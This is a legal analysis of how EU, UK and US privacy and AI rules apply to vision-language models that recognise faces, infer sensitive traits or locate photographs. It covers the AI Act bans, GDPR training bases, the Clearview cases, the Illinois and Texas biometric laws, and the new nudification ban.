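It is harder to say whether the ban covers a developer's stored training pictures than whether it covers the weights. LAION once offered an index of CLIP vectors that let people search its collection with a picture. Such an index is built for fast retrieval, and a good encoder can match faces with it. The Commission says it is enough that a database "can be used" for facial recognition, but also that face databases which nobody uses to recognise people fall outside the ban. These two statements lead to opposite conclusions about an index that people use to find pictures of cats but could also use to find a neighbour.

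Someone who scrapes faces indiscriminately, computes their vectors with an open encoder and stores those vectors for searching has built a facial recognition database, even if the encoder came from a general model.

### The exclusion for fictitious people

The Commission also says that this ban does not stop developers from scraping large numbers of faces to build models that generate pictures of people who don't exist, because such systems do not lead to the recognition of real people. Another exclusion covers face databases for training or testing AI models "where the persons are not identified".

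Neither exclusion settles the case of a VLM that can recognise real people. The reason for the first doesn't apply to such a model, and the second depends on what "identified" means. A set of celebrity photographs captioned with names doesn't qualify if the training data must not include the identities of the people pictured, but it may qualify if the requirement is that nobody uses the data to find out who someone is. The Commission doesn't discuss models that learn from such photographs and can later supply the names themselves.

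Even image generators don't always fit the description of making fictitious people. The NAMESAKES experiments showed that they can also draw famous real people by name. The Future of Privacy Forum questions whether the exclusion adequately accounts for increasingly sophisticated deepfakes, and notes that data protection and copyright law still apply to the scraping.

A developer who doesn't qualify for an exclusion breaks the ban only if the four conditions also hold. *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, from the law firm CMS, gives collecting millions of social media photographs to train facial recognition models as an example of a banned practice, but the Commission's own section on scraping doesn't go that far. A face recognition network is separate from the database of faces it searches, and Article 5(1)(e) mentions only the database.

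### Search engines that store only links

Digital rights groups have objected that a face search engine might escape the ban by storing links instead of photographs. Their concern comes from a short passage in which the Commission discusses systems that search the internet for faces that match a picture of a person. The Commission treats this as targeted scraping, because the search concerns one person, and finds it "questionable" whether the matches would be in a database.

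The objection that this wording is too loose is correct, but storing only links shouldn't be enough to escape the ban. The engine still needs an index of face vectors to search quickly, and those vectors and links are a collection of data organised for rapid retrieval, whether or not the company keeps the pictures. The Commission's example of a banned system also turns scraped faces into mathematical representations and indexes them. Although a user may search for only one person, the engine must first scrape everyone's faces, and that collection is untargeted.

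The passage may give more protection to a VLM that searches the live web. If an assistant compares the photograph of the woman at the tram stop with her employer's staff portraits, it looks at a defined group of people and may keep nothing. That is probably outside Article 5(1)(e), even though the user may learn as much as from a face search engine. If the assistant queries another company's face index, the question is whether that company built the index lawfully.

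The ban also doesn't cover existing databases that their owners no longer expand with AI scraping, because it applies only to creating or expanding a database. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that police might therefore continue to use databases built before the ban, subject to data protection law. It also leaves open whether they may use one built outside the EU.

### What regulators decided about Clearview

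European authorities had acted against Clearview before the AI Act existed, using the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR applies to personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. An organisation that decides why and how to use such data needs a legal basis, such as consent. Article 9 gives extra protection to biometric data used to identify a person.

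The Future of Privacy Forum summarises three of the decisions. Italy's authority fined Clearview €20 million in February 2022, banned further collection and ordered it to erase data about people in Italy. France's CNIL fined the company €20 million in October 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it just over €30 million in September 2024. Between them, the authorities found that Clearview had no legal basis for the processing, had unlawfully processed biometric data, and had failed to respect people's rights to see and erase their data.

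These decisions don't automatically apply to VLM training, because the facts are unusually damaging to Clearview. Clearview collected faces to identify people, and its clients then did so. The Commission writes in its guidelines that no legal basis in the GDPR could justify untargeted scraping to build a face recognition database. It says nothing comparable about crawling the web to train a general model.

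Enforcement against Clearview has been slow because the company is in the United States. The UK fined it £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete data about people in the UK. A lower tribunal overturned this in 2023, but in October 2025 the Upper Tribunal decided that UK data protection law did apply to Clearview. The company took the case to the Court of Appeal. Burt reports that Clearview denies monitoring people's behaviour, one of the grounds on which the law can apply to a foreign company, and says a deletion order could end its business.

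Clearview also argues that it is exempt because its clients are foreign police forces. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reported that Privacy International rejects this argument. The court scheduled the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026. A VLM developer that offers a chatbot to people in the UK or the EU would find it harder to argue that the law doesn't apply, since offering services to people there is a separate ground for applying it.

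A Canadian ruling shows why it's difficult to write a rule on collecting images that covers Clearview but no one else. In May 2025 a court in Alberta upheld the province's order against the company. But the judge also found that part of the province's privacy law restricted freedom of expression too much, because its consent requirement was broad enough to affect ordinary search engines.

### Did VLM developers have a legal basis for training?

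Asking everyone in a web crawl for consent is practically impossible, so developers usually rely on "legitimate interest". The EDPB describes a test in three steps:

1. The developer must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest. Building a conversational assistant can qualify.
2. The processing must be necessary, with no less intrusive way to achieve the same thing.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data must not override the developer's interest.

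The second step is difficult for a model that names people, because an assistant can learn to read receipts and explain charts without learning which face belongs to which name. A developer could leave out some sources, blur faces or replace the names in captions with invented ones, and the EDPB lists replacing names among the possible safeguards. Webster and Furon's results suggest that weak blurring may not work. Recognising public figures may be useful for describing news photographs, but this wouldn't explain why the model needs to learn the names of people with ten pictures online.

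For the third step, authorities may consider what people could reasonably expect, including whether they know their data are online. People have a right to object, but the woman at the tram stop can't use it if a stranger posted her picture and she never found out. The EDPB suggests offering an opt-out before training and waiting a reasonable time between collecting the data and training on them, which helps people who keep track of how their data are used.

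In 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. After a summary review, it accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. Meta had told its users about the training and given them a way to object, but a company that scrapes strangers' pictures has no such relationship with those people.

Sensitive data are a harder problem, because legitimate interest alone isn't enough to justify processing information about health, religion or sexual orientation, for example. Under the GDPR, a photograph of a face usually counts as biometric data only if it undergoes technical processing aimed at identifying the person. But a captioned picture from a clinic or a Pride march may reveal sensitive information without any face recognition. The EDPB cites a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on data that someone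 collects all at once and can't separate. The court held that if even one item is sensitive and no exception applies, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set.

Taken literally, that rule could make most large web crawls unlawful. Using only public pictures doesn't solve the problem, because the person shown must have clearly intended to make the information public. The EDPB accepted legitimate interest as a basis for some AI training, but it expressly left sensitive data out of its analysis, so it did not find that VLM training was lawful.

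### When is a model anonymous?

If a model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the weights themselves, although it still applied to the training. The EDPB rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, and leaves the authorities to decide case by case. They should consider both direct extraction from the weights and answers to ordinary questions. If $e_i$ is the likelihood that someone can extract personal data about person $i$ from the model, and $q_i$ the likelihood of getting them by asking it questions, the standard is roughly

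$$\max_i\ \max(e_i, q_i) \approx 0$$

The maximum matters because the EDPB requires the likelihood to be insignificant for every person whose data the developer used. Suppose a model can name one person in a thousand with 90% reliability and can't name anyone else. The average likelihood is 0.09%, but the model isn't anonymous. A VLM that readily names actors it saw in training should therefore fail the test, even if it can't name almost anyone else in its training data.

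When judging whether a model is anonymous, authorities must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time and available technology. They may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can use. They should also consider direct access to the weights, so a chatbot's refusal to name people doesn't make the model behind it anonymous. Passing tests against known attacks proves only that the model resists those attacks. If an authority can't confirm from the developer's documents that the anonymization measures worked, it may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

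Hamburg's data protection authority took a different view in a July 2024 discussion paper on large language models, five months before the EDPB's opinion. It argued that such models store no personal data, because they break text into tokens and learn mathematical relationships between them, and no single token contains information about a person. In its view, people can't demand access to their data in a model or have those data erased from it, but they can make such requests about a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The authority agreed that training must comply with the GDPR, but said that a violation during training wouldn't make later use of the model unlawful.

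Hamburg's argument is less convincing for VLMs that name people. Breaking names into tokens and faces into visual features doesn't matter much if the finished model can still match a face to a name. Hamburg's paper was about text models, so it didn't cover evidence from face recognition. The EDPB's test, which depends on what someone can get out of a model, fits that evidence better. It also carries more weight, because national authorities must take the utmost account of the EDPB's opinion when they investigate.

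### What follows if the training was unlawful

An authority can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawfully used part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, it can order the deletion of the whole dataset or of the model itself, as long as that is proportionate. It may consider whether retraining could fix the problem. Authorities would probably hesitate to order the deletion of a model that millions of people use if the problem involved only a small share of its training pictures.

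The effect on later use depends on who uses the model and whether it still contains personal data. The EDPB considers three situations:

- If the developer uses its own model and the model still contains personal data, an authority should decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too. When the developer relies on legitimate interest again, the earlier violation counts against it.
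- If another company uses such a model, it should check where the training data came from and whether a court or authority has found a violation. The more risk its use creates, the more thorough the check should be.
- If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's operation, and the unlawful training shouldn't affect it. The law still covers any new personal data that users put in.

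The second situation matters most for open-weight models. A company that downloads a VLM usually can't inspect the billions of pictures it was trained on, and the developer may have published little about them. An order to delete the model would also be hard to enforce against everyone who already has a copy. National law can add to the consequences. The EDPB mentions an Italian provision that bans the use of data processed in breach of the privacy rules.

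### The EU's planned changes

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that includes new GDPR rules on AI training. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026 that member states had agreed on their position. Earlier that month, Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reported that the camps in the European Parliament were still far apart. The changes are not yet law. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, after which negotiations can begin.

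A new article in the Council's text, 88bis, says that AI developers and operators may process personal data on the basis of legitimate interest. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that the balancing test and the right to object would remain. Both it and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* report that the definition of personal data would stay the same.

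The privacy group noyb reads the text very differently. Its *AI* (2026) calls the text "digital expropriation" and argues that AI companies' interests would almost automatically outweigh people's rights. It adds that the safeguards in the new article already apply to all processing, so repeating them gives nobody extra protection. The new article wouldn't automatically make every use lawful, because it refers to a legal basis that still requires balancing these interests and rights. But noyb reasonably argues that authorities and courts might find it harder to rule against a developer once the law names AI training as an acceptable purpose.

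According to noyb, Germany supported the Council's text, but Rudl reports that Germany voted against it, along with Austria and Estonia. The German objections that Rudl and KIberblick describe concern cookie rules, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, so its vote wasn't necessarily against AI training.

For VLMs, the most important change may be the exception for sensitive data. It would cover only data that ended up in a training set unintentionally. A developer that found such data would have to delete them or, if it couldn't for technical reasons, stop them from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties.

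This would remove much of the uncertainty about web crawls that happen to contain a few sensitive pictures. It would be less help to developers who deliberately collect data to train a model to recognise people, because that data would be hard to call incidental. It would also turn part of a collection rule into a duty about outputs, which developers could try to meet with refusals and filters.

### Illinois and Texas

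The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR, and its strictest rules on faces come from state laws. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to inform people in writing and get a written release before it collects a "scan of hand or face geometry". People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. A 2024 amendment stopped them from claiming these amounts for every repeated scan.

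The law excludes photographs, so downloading a picture of someone isn't a violation in itself, but measuring the face in it may be. Federal judges in Illinois have allowed claims about face measurements taken from photographs, and Clearview's vectors are an obvious target for such claims. A VLM's encoder also turns pictures into vectors, but it encodes the whole scene, and the developer needn't keep the vectors after training. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court in California held that a set of numbers derived from a face isn't covered if it can't identify anyone. The OpenCLIP encoder's high score on easy face pairs could therefore help someone suing a VLM developer, while the weaker encoders would be easier to defend.

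Geography may be a bigger obstacle, because the law covers only conduct that takes place mainly in Illinois. In 2022 a federal judge in Washington State ruled for Microsoft on this ground in a case about a research dataset of faces taken from Flickr. The people suing lived in Illinois, but the company had downloaded the dataset elsewhere. Many VLM developers could make the same argument about training. A later request to identify someone may be easier to connect to Illinois, for example if a user there uploads a picture of another resident. Each request can involve a new scan, so a company that trained its model lawfully may still need a release when the model compares faces.

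The most recent major ruling leaves these questions open because it didn't decide whether Clearview's scraping was lawful. Clearview had settled a nationwide class action with an unusual deal that gave class members a stake in the company's future value instead of immediate cash. *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say* (Bilyk, 2026) reported in July that a federal appeals court had thrown out the deal. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* explains that the judges wanted someone representing the nationwide class to agree to it, and that they considered that class's benefits "meager".

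Texas has a similar law on "face geometry", but only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Amendments passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026 exempt the use of biometric identifiers for developing and training AI, unless someone uses or deploys the system to uniquely identify a specific individual. If a company collects identifiers for training and later uses them for another commercial purpose that isn't exempt, the law's storage and destruction rules and its penalties apply.

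Clearview can't use this exemption because its product exists to identify people, but the developer of a general VLM usually can. The exemption depends on how the system is used, and it's unclear from the amendment whether a developer loses it when a customer breaks the developer's terms by using the model to identify someone.

Under the amendments, a picture on the web doesn't show that the person in it agreed to biometric collection, unless that person made the picture public. This protects the woman at the tram stop if someone else posted her photograph, but it may not cover selfies she posted herself. The European Commission is stricter and doesn't treat posting a selfie on social media as consent to inclusion in a face recognition database.

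### Who still has to follow the collection rules

Companies that run face search engines remain the clearest targets of these rules. They need to collect and index faces to offer their product, so both the EU ban and the biometric laws apply to their core business. But it is difficult to make a foreign company pay its fines and delete its data.

VLM developers have to justify their training under the GDPR, and some may have trained unlawfully. But the EU's ban on face databases is unlikely to apply to them, and Texas has largely exempted training. Illinois law may apply to a developer whose encoder measures faces, if enough of the conduct takes place in the state. None of these rules clearly requires a developer to make sure a lawfully trained model can't recognise anyone.

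Under the GDPR, a company that uses someone else's VLM has to check the model's origins if the model still contains personal data. If the company adds its own collection of faces, it takes on new duties. An employer that compares a protester's photograph with 200 staff portraits is using biometric data to identify people and needs a valid reason under Article 9 of the GDPR, even though it isn't scraping the web indiscriminately.

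Private individuals have the fewest duties. The AI Act's obligations for deployers don't cover purely personal use, and the GDPR exempts personal and household activities, though courts interpret this exemption narrowly. A suspicious partner who asks a chatbot to compare two photographs hasn't scraped anything or built a database, so a rule would have to cover the comparison itself to apply to them.

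## Do rules on use reach them instead?

Several of the EU's Article 5 bans depend on what an AI system does, regardless of how its developer collected the training pictures. An employer who uses an ordinary chatbot for a banned purpose breaks the law just like one who buys a special tool for it. The bans are less clear about what the company offering the chatbot must do. They also do not cover geolocation or most private snooping, though data protection law covers some of these uses.

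### What paragraph 40 expects of providers

Paragraph 40 of the Commission's guidelines covers general-purpose systems. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains, the Commission applies the prohibitions to every AI system, whether or not it has a specific purpose. Deployers are responsible for how they use a system, and "use" includes misuse. Providers should not release a system that is "reasonably likely" to behave or be used in a banned way.

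According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025), the Commission expects providers to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse, such as technical measures, user controls or restrictions on use. It also expects them to exclude banned practices in their terms and give customers clear instructions. These duties must be proportionate and depend on who is best placed to prevent the harm.

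"Reasonably likely" can't refer to the chance that anyone at all will misuse the system. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and one in 100,000 of them tries something that Article 5 prohibits. The expected number of users who try is

$$100{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 1{,}000$$

so the provider of any popular chatbot could be certain of some attempts. It makes more sense to ask how easily an attempt succeeds once the safeguards are in place, which testers can measure.

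A provider could object that the Act's own definitions are narrower. The Act defines a biometric categorisation system as one whose purpose is to assign people to categories using their biometric data. A general assistant has no such purpose until a user gives it one, so perhaps only the user breaks the ban. The Commission's reading would prevent more harm, but it isn't binding, and Article 5 doesn't mention general-purpose systems. PYMNTS's *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act* points out that Article 5 doesn't use the terms "provider" and "deployer" either, although the guidelines suggest that it mainly applies to providers and deployers. A company facing a large fine would have reason to take this argument to court.

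### The system and the model beneath it

Article 5 applies to AI systems, and the guidelines discuss general-purpose systems rather than the models they run on. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. For example, Qwen3-VL's downloadable weights are a model, and a chat app that runs on them is a system.

Suppose a start-up downloads those weights, builds a photo assistant and sells it to a department store. The start-up is the assistant's provider and the store is its deployer. This is true whether customers use the assistant through the cloud or install a copy, and whether or not they pay for it.

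If the store builds the assistant for its own staff, it is probably both provider and deployer, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. The Commission extends this to in-house development. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that this extension is hard to reconcile with the Act's exemption for research and testing before a system reaches the market.

Alibaba, which published the weights, may have no duties under Article 5 for the store's assistant. It has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, but none specifically bans a model from recognising people.

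### Sorting people by their faces

The ban on sensitive biometric categorisation covers using bodily data to infer any of a short list of traits, including religion and sexual orientation. A recruiter who uploads applicants' portraits to a chatbot and asks which of them are gay falls under the ban. The ban covers the attempt to infer the trait, so it applies even though the answers are probably worthless. The Bundesnetzagentur gives the similar example of a social media platform that sorts people by their assumed sexual orientation.

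If the recruiter asks the chatbot to infer an applicant's religion from a crucifix on the wall behind them, the request probably falls outside the ban, because a crucifix isn't bodily data. The ban therefore doesn't cover guesses from objects, even though these can be much better than the unreliable guesses from faces that it does cover. The list of traits also omits age, sex and health, so a chatbot can estimate an applicant's age from a portrait without breaking this rule.

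A VLM makes the boundary harder to enforce because it processes the face and the crucifix together, and the reasons it gives for its answer may be wrong. An authority could cover the face in one copy of the picture and the crucifix in another, then compare the answers, as Luo and colleagues did with the cross on a church in Suzhou.

Labelling faces is sometimes lawful. WSGR Data Advisor reports that developers may label biometric data by ethnic group to make sure a training set represents different groups and to prevent discrimination. A developer could use a VLM for this, even though the same labels would be illegal in a tool for screening tenants.

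### Reading emotions at work and in education

The ban on inferring emotions applies only in workplaces and education, including remote work and job applicants. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #25* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, explains that the Commission also limits the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as facial expressions, posture or typing rhythm.

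The ban covers a manager who gives a chatbot stills from a video call and asks which employees look angry. It doesn't cover one who pastes in the employees' written messages and asks the same question, because CMS lists inferring emotion from written text among the permitted uses. Whether the ban applies depends on the method, even though the messages may reveal more about morale than the faces do.

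Customers get less protection than employees. A call centre may not use webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but it may use voice recognition to track its customers' emotions. Since a recording contains both voices, the company would need to make sure the system analyses only the customer's.

The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. A therapeutic application may qualify, but a tool that monitors employees for stress or burnout does not. Fatigue and pain count as physical states rather than emotions, so a system may look for signs of tiredness in a pilot. Under the Act, a system that only detects an employee's smile doesn't infer an emotion, but it does if it concludes from the smile that the employee is happy. A chatbot can therefore infer an emotion by writing "happy" instead of "smiling" in a caption.

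It is unclear whether the ban covers systems for which emotion inference is only a secondary function. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* gives the example of a meeting transcription tool that can also infer emotions. For a VLM, reading emotions is one function among thousands. An employer who asks a VLM to read emotions has made that the purpose of the request, so the uncertainty matters most for the provider. If secondary functions don't count, a provider could take no precautions and still sell employers a general assistant that reads emotions.

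### Live identification by police

Suppose police give a chatbot 20 watchlist portraits, then send it a new picture from a street camera every few seconds and ask whether any of those 20 people are walking past. The ban on live identification covers this unless one of its exceptions applies, such as a targeted search for a kidnapping victim. The VLMs in published tests are too slow to do this well for a crowd, but police could compare faces faster by using a VLM's image encoder.

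A detective who compares a still from last week's recording with the same portraits falls outside the ban, because the identification isn't live. The Act treats this use as high-risk instead, so it is lawful if the provider and the police meet certain conditions.

A general model could also name a passer-by from what it learned in training. The Act defines remote biometric identification as comparing a person's biometric data with data in a reference database. If a model's weights aren't a database, officers who ask a VLM to name the politicians in a live picture of a protest may escape the ban. This gap now affects mostly famous people, but it could affect others as models learn to name more people.

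The live identification ban also differs from the other three because it covers only the use of a system. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the bans in points (a) to (g) of Article 5(1) also cover placing a system on the market and putting it into service. Live identification is point (h), so the provider duty in paragraph 40 barely applies to it, and the police bear the legal responsibility.

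### Private users and their chatbots

Because the Act's deployer duties don't cover purely personal use, a man who asks a chatbot whether his brother looks gay doesn't breach the categorisation ban himself. The chatbot's provider must still comply, even if it knows all its customers are private individuals. The Commission's example of personal use is someone using a facial recognition system at home.

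The exemption makes the provider's safeguards more important, because there may be no one else to hold responsible under Article 5. Whether the exemption applies depends on what the user is doing. A landlord who checks applicants, even from home, is engaged in a business activity and isn't exempt.

### When an answer becomes personal data

The GDPR applies to anything a chatbot infers about an identifiable person, although it has no list of banned AI practices. For example, Privacy International used a balcony photograph in its work on geolocation. If a user knows whose account the picture came from, a chatbot's estimate of where it was taken is information about that person, and therefore personal data. The same estimate may just be a fact about a building if no one can connect the picture with anyone.

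The estimate can be personal data even if it is wrong. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about exam scripts, the EU's Court of Justice held that personal data can include opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments. A guess that the person on the balcony lives in Lisbon, works as a nurse or earns €40,000 a year fits this description. An organisation that keeps the guess must take reasonable steps to ensure it is accurate, and needs a legal basis for making it.

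Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to some guessed information. In a 2022 case about a Lithuanian rule that made officials' private interests public, the Court of Justice treated a partner's name as sensitive data because it could indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the court added that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct. The recruiter who guesses an applicant's religion from a crucifix may therefore break the GDPR even if the AI Act's ban doesn't apply.

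Now suppose that a woman is standing on the balcony. The GDPR's rule on biometric data applies only if someone processes her picture to identify her, so three requests to the same chatbot have different results:

- If a user asks for a description of the picture, the model computes vectors from it, but nobody is trying to identify the woman. Article 9's rule on biometric data probably doesn't apply.
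- If an employer asks whether she is the woman in a staff portrait, the model analyses both faces to confirm her identity. That is very likely biometric processing, even if the model wasn't built for faces.
- If someone asks for her ethnicity, the answer is sensitive because of what it claims about her. For this purpose it doesn't matter whether the processing could identify her.

The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does, because it doesn't require that the data allow identification. A chatbot that infers ethnicity from a face can therefore use data that counts as biometric under the AI Act but not under the GDPR. The model may make nearly the same calculations in all three cases, so a provider that wants to treat them differently has to look at the user's question.

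The household exemption may cover a private user here too, but probably not one who publishes the woman's address. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice held that putting people's details on a public web page was not a purely personal activity. The GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing, so a user's exemption doesn't cover the chatbot's provider.

In practice, the woman would have trouble using her rights. She can ask an organisation for the data it holds about her and object to how it uses that data, but only if she knows which organisation to ask. She may not know, because a user could find her building from the photograph and never tell anyone.

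### Who enforces the rules, and when

EU countries had until August 2025 to name authorities to enforce Article 5. In early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum found that none had announced any action under it, and it is unclear whether any has since. The bans have therefore barely been tested, and companies had no court ruling on paragraph 40 to follow.

*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) announced that the Commission's AI Office and national authorities had begun enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, a separate task from enforcing Article 5. It can request information, evaluate a model and order restrictions. The table shows how the rules differ.

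| Rules | Who has to comply | When they apply | Maximum fine, whichever is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Mainly providers and deployers of systems | Since February 2025; nudification since December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| General-purpose models | Providers of models | Since August 2025, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
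| Telling people about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Deployers of systems | Since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk biometric systems | Providers and deployers of systems | From December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |

Model providers have to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to health, safety, rights or society. A model's ability to find one person's home doesn't clearly pose a systemic risk, but it might if it made stalking easy across the EU.

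The delay to the high-risk rules matters because those rules cover many uses just outside the bans, such as reading customers' emotions or identifying people from recorded video. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the law postponing them entered into force on 27 July 2026. Until December 2027, a shop that uses a chatbot to read customers' faces mainly has to tell them about it and comply with the GDPR. After that, the shop may take on a provider's duties if it turns a general assistant into a high-risk system. *Guidelines for the application of the requirements of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, lists the disclosure rules that already apply.

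The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also divides responsibility for chatbots. The AI Office has exclusive power, with some exceptions, over systems when the same company or corporate group made both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. That should cover OpenAI's and Google's own chatbots. National authorities still supervise an unrelated employer that uses one of these chatbots. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act against the provider, the office has up to four months to state whether it will, and it must give reasons if it won't.

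When Meta AI operates inside a very large platform such as Instagram, the European Commission has the enforcement powers, but it starts with the risk assessments, protective measures and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires of the platform. Ireland has proposed splitting national enforcement between authorities, and other countries may do the same. The Irish bill would have the Workplace Relations Commission enforce the ban on emotion recognition at work and the data protection authority enforce parts of other bans. An employee who complains about a chatbot could then have to deal with one authority about the employer while another considers the provider.

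### A ban defined by the result

The newest Article 5 ban covers "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nude images. The ban, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), prohibits marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A parallel provision covers child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, and both define the prohibited practice by what the system produces, regardless of the developer's training data.

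The European Union's regulation explains in its preamble how the ban applies to general systems. It covers providers in two situations. The first is when they intend the system to produce such material. The other requires both of the following:

1. Producing the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome.
2. The provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and, where necessary, correct it.

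The preamble states that providers remain free to develop the underlying technical capability. Possible safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently less likely. Providers must also consider foreseeable ways around the safeguards that don't require significant technical modification. If a simple change of wording reliably gets past a refusal, that would therefore count against the provider.

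Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. Someone who uses a poorly protected image generator to make holiday cards does not break it, and neither does someone who gets a nude image by accident. A teenager who makes a nude image of a classmate may escape the Act's penalties under the personal-use exemption, but criminal law may still apply.

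This is a clearer version of paragraph 40 because lawmakers set out the foreseeability test themselves. That could help or hurt authorities trying to apply the older bans to general chatbots. A provider could argue that lawmakers spelled out the test for nudification because the older bans don't contain one. The Commission could answer that the idea isn't new, since the preamble describes the amendment partly as a way to clarify companies' obligations. The Commission's 2025 guidelines don't cover the new bans, but it is consulting on draft guidelines for them until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

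Lawmakers could try the same approach with face identification, by requiring safeguards wherever naming a stranger is a foreseeable and reproducible result. This would be harder to enforce. A filter can recognise a nude image, even if it can't tell whether the person agreed to it, but when a model names a woman in a photograph, the output is the same whether the user is writing a newspaper caption or stalking her. Safeguards against finding locations would be harder still, because most people who ask where a picture was taken have an innocent reason.

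### The case for regulating use

In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), the legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that the law should focus less on the type of data and more on how people use them and the harm and risk that result. He points out that algorithms can infer sensitive facts, such as a person's religion, from ordinary data, so any category of specially protected data either expands to cover nearly everything or leaves out data that can do the same damage.

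VLMs support the first part of this argument. A picture of a kitchen isn't sensitive on its face, but it may show a prescription or a tax form. A rule that covered every picture from which a model could infer something sensitive would restrict most photography. A use rule can allow the picture but prohibit an insurer from searching it for signs of illness.

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt propose a more specific rule in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argue that data protection law gives people too little control over what organisations infer about them, and less than it gives them over the data they provide themselves. For high-risk inferences, an organisation would have to explain in advance why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and reliable.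 People could also challenge the result afterwards.

This test would handle the recruiter better than the AI Act's biometric rule does. Guessing sexual orientation from a portrait would fail the test because the guess is unreliable and irrelevant to hiring. Guessing religion from a crucifix might be accurate, but the recruiter would have no acceptable reason to use it in hiring. Requiring such justifications is much less useful against a stalker, who makes no formal decision and does not intend to explain their actions.

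### The case for regulating collection

A rule on collection can apply before anyone has a tool to misuse, and compliance is easier to check than with a rule on use. A crawl leaves files, server records and purchase contracts, and regulators established in some detail how Clearview gathered its pictures. Millions of people may use a chatbot in private, and to find the few who make prohibited requests, someone has to monitor conversations, which intrudes on everyone else's privacy. Even the nudification rules require providers to comply with privacy law when they track misuse.

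Solove himself doesn't think that regulating use makes scraping harmless. In *The Great Scrape*, he and Woodrow Hartzog argue that mass scraping of personal data conflicts with basic privacy principles, including consent and limits on what data may be used for, even if the data are publicly available. Their argument concerns what people lose when a company takes their data, whether or not the company later causes measurable harm. A country can therefore regulate both scraping and use.

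Sexual deepfakes show what can go wrong when the law applies only after harm is done. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 46 women, about one in six of the female members, and four men "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Eight women appeared in manipulated images that were still online. In another category, the names of 22 members appeared on pages that linked directly to tools for making such images.

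The researchers complain that EU rules apply only after the damage is done, rely on victims to find and report the images, and put the strongest duties on the largest platforms, although most of the material is on small sites. They published their findings in October 2026, before the nudification ban applied, so the findings are not evidence that the ban has failed. Prevention depends on how early a rule applies, and a rule on use can apply when the provider releases the system. A ban on releasing an unsafe tool applies earlier than a duty to remove the images it produces, though both are rules on use.

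### Both kinds of rule on open-weight models

Rules on use are hard to enforce for open-weight models because the developer can't see what people do with their copies. Alibaba's licence for Qwen3-VL can prohibit stalking, but a stalker is unlikely to obey it. The user may be exempt from the AI Act because the use is personal, and Alibaba may not count as the provider of a system when it publishes only weights.

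The nudification rules partly recognise this problem. The European Union's regulation requires corrective measures to be reasonable for the way the provider distributes the system, including open-source releases. The publisher of a downloadable generator may therefore have to do less after release than a company that runs a website. It is unclear whether retraining a model to stop it refusing requests is a "significant technical modification". If it is, the publisher may not be responsible for a change that a skilled user can make in an afternoon. Shultz and colleagues want the nudification ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models and the sites that direct people to the tools.

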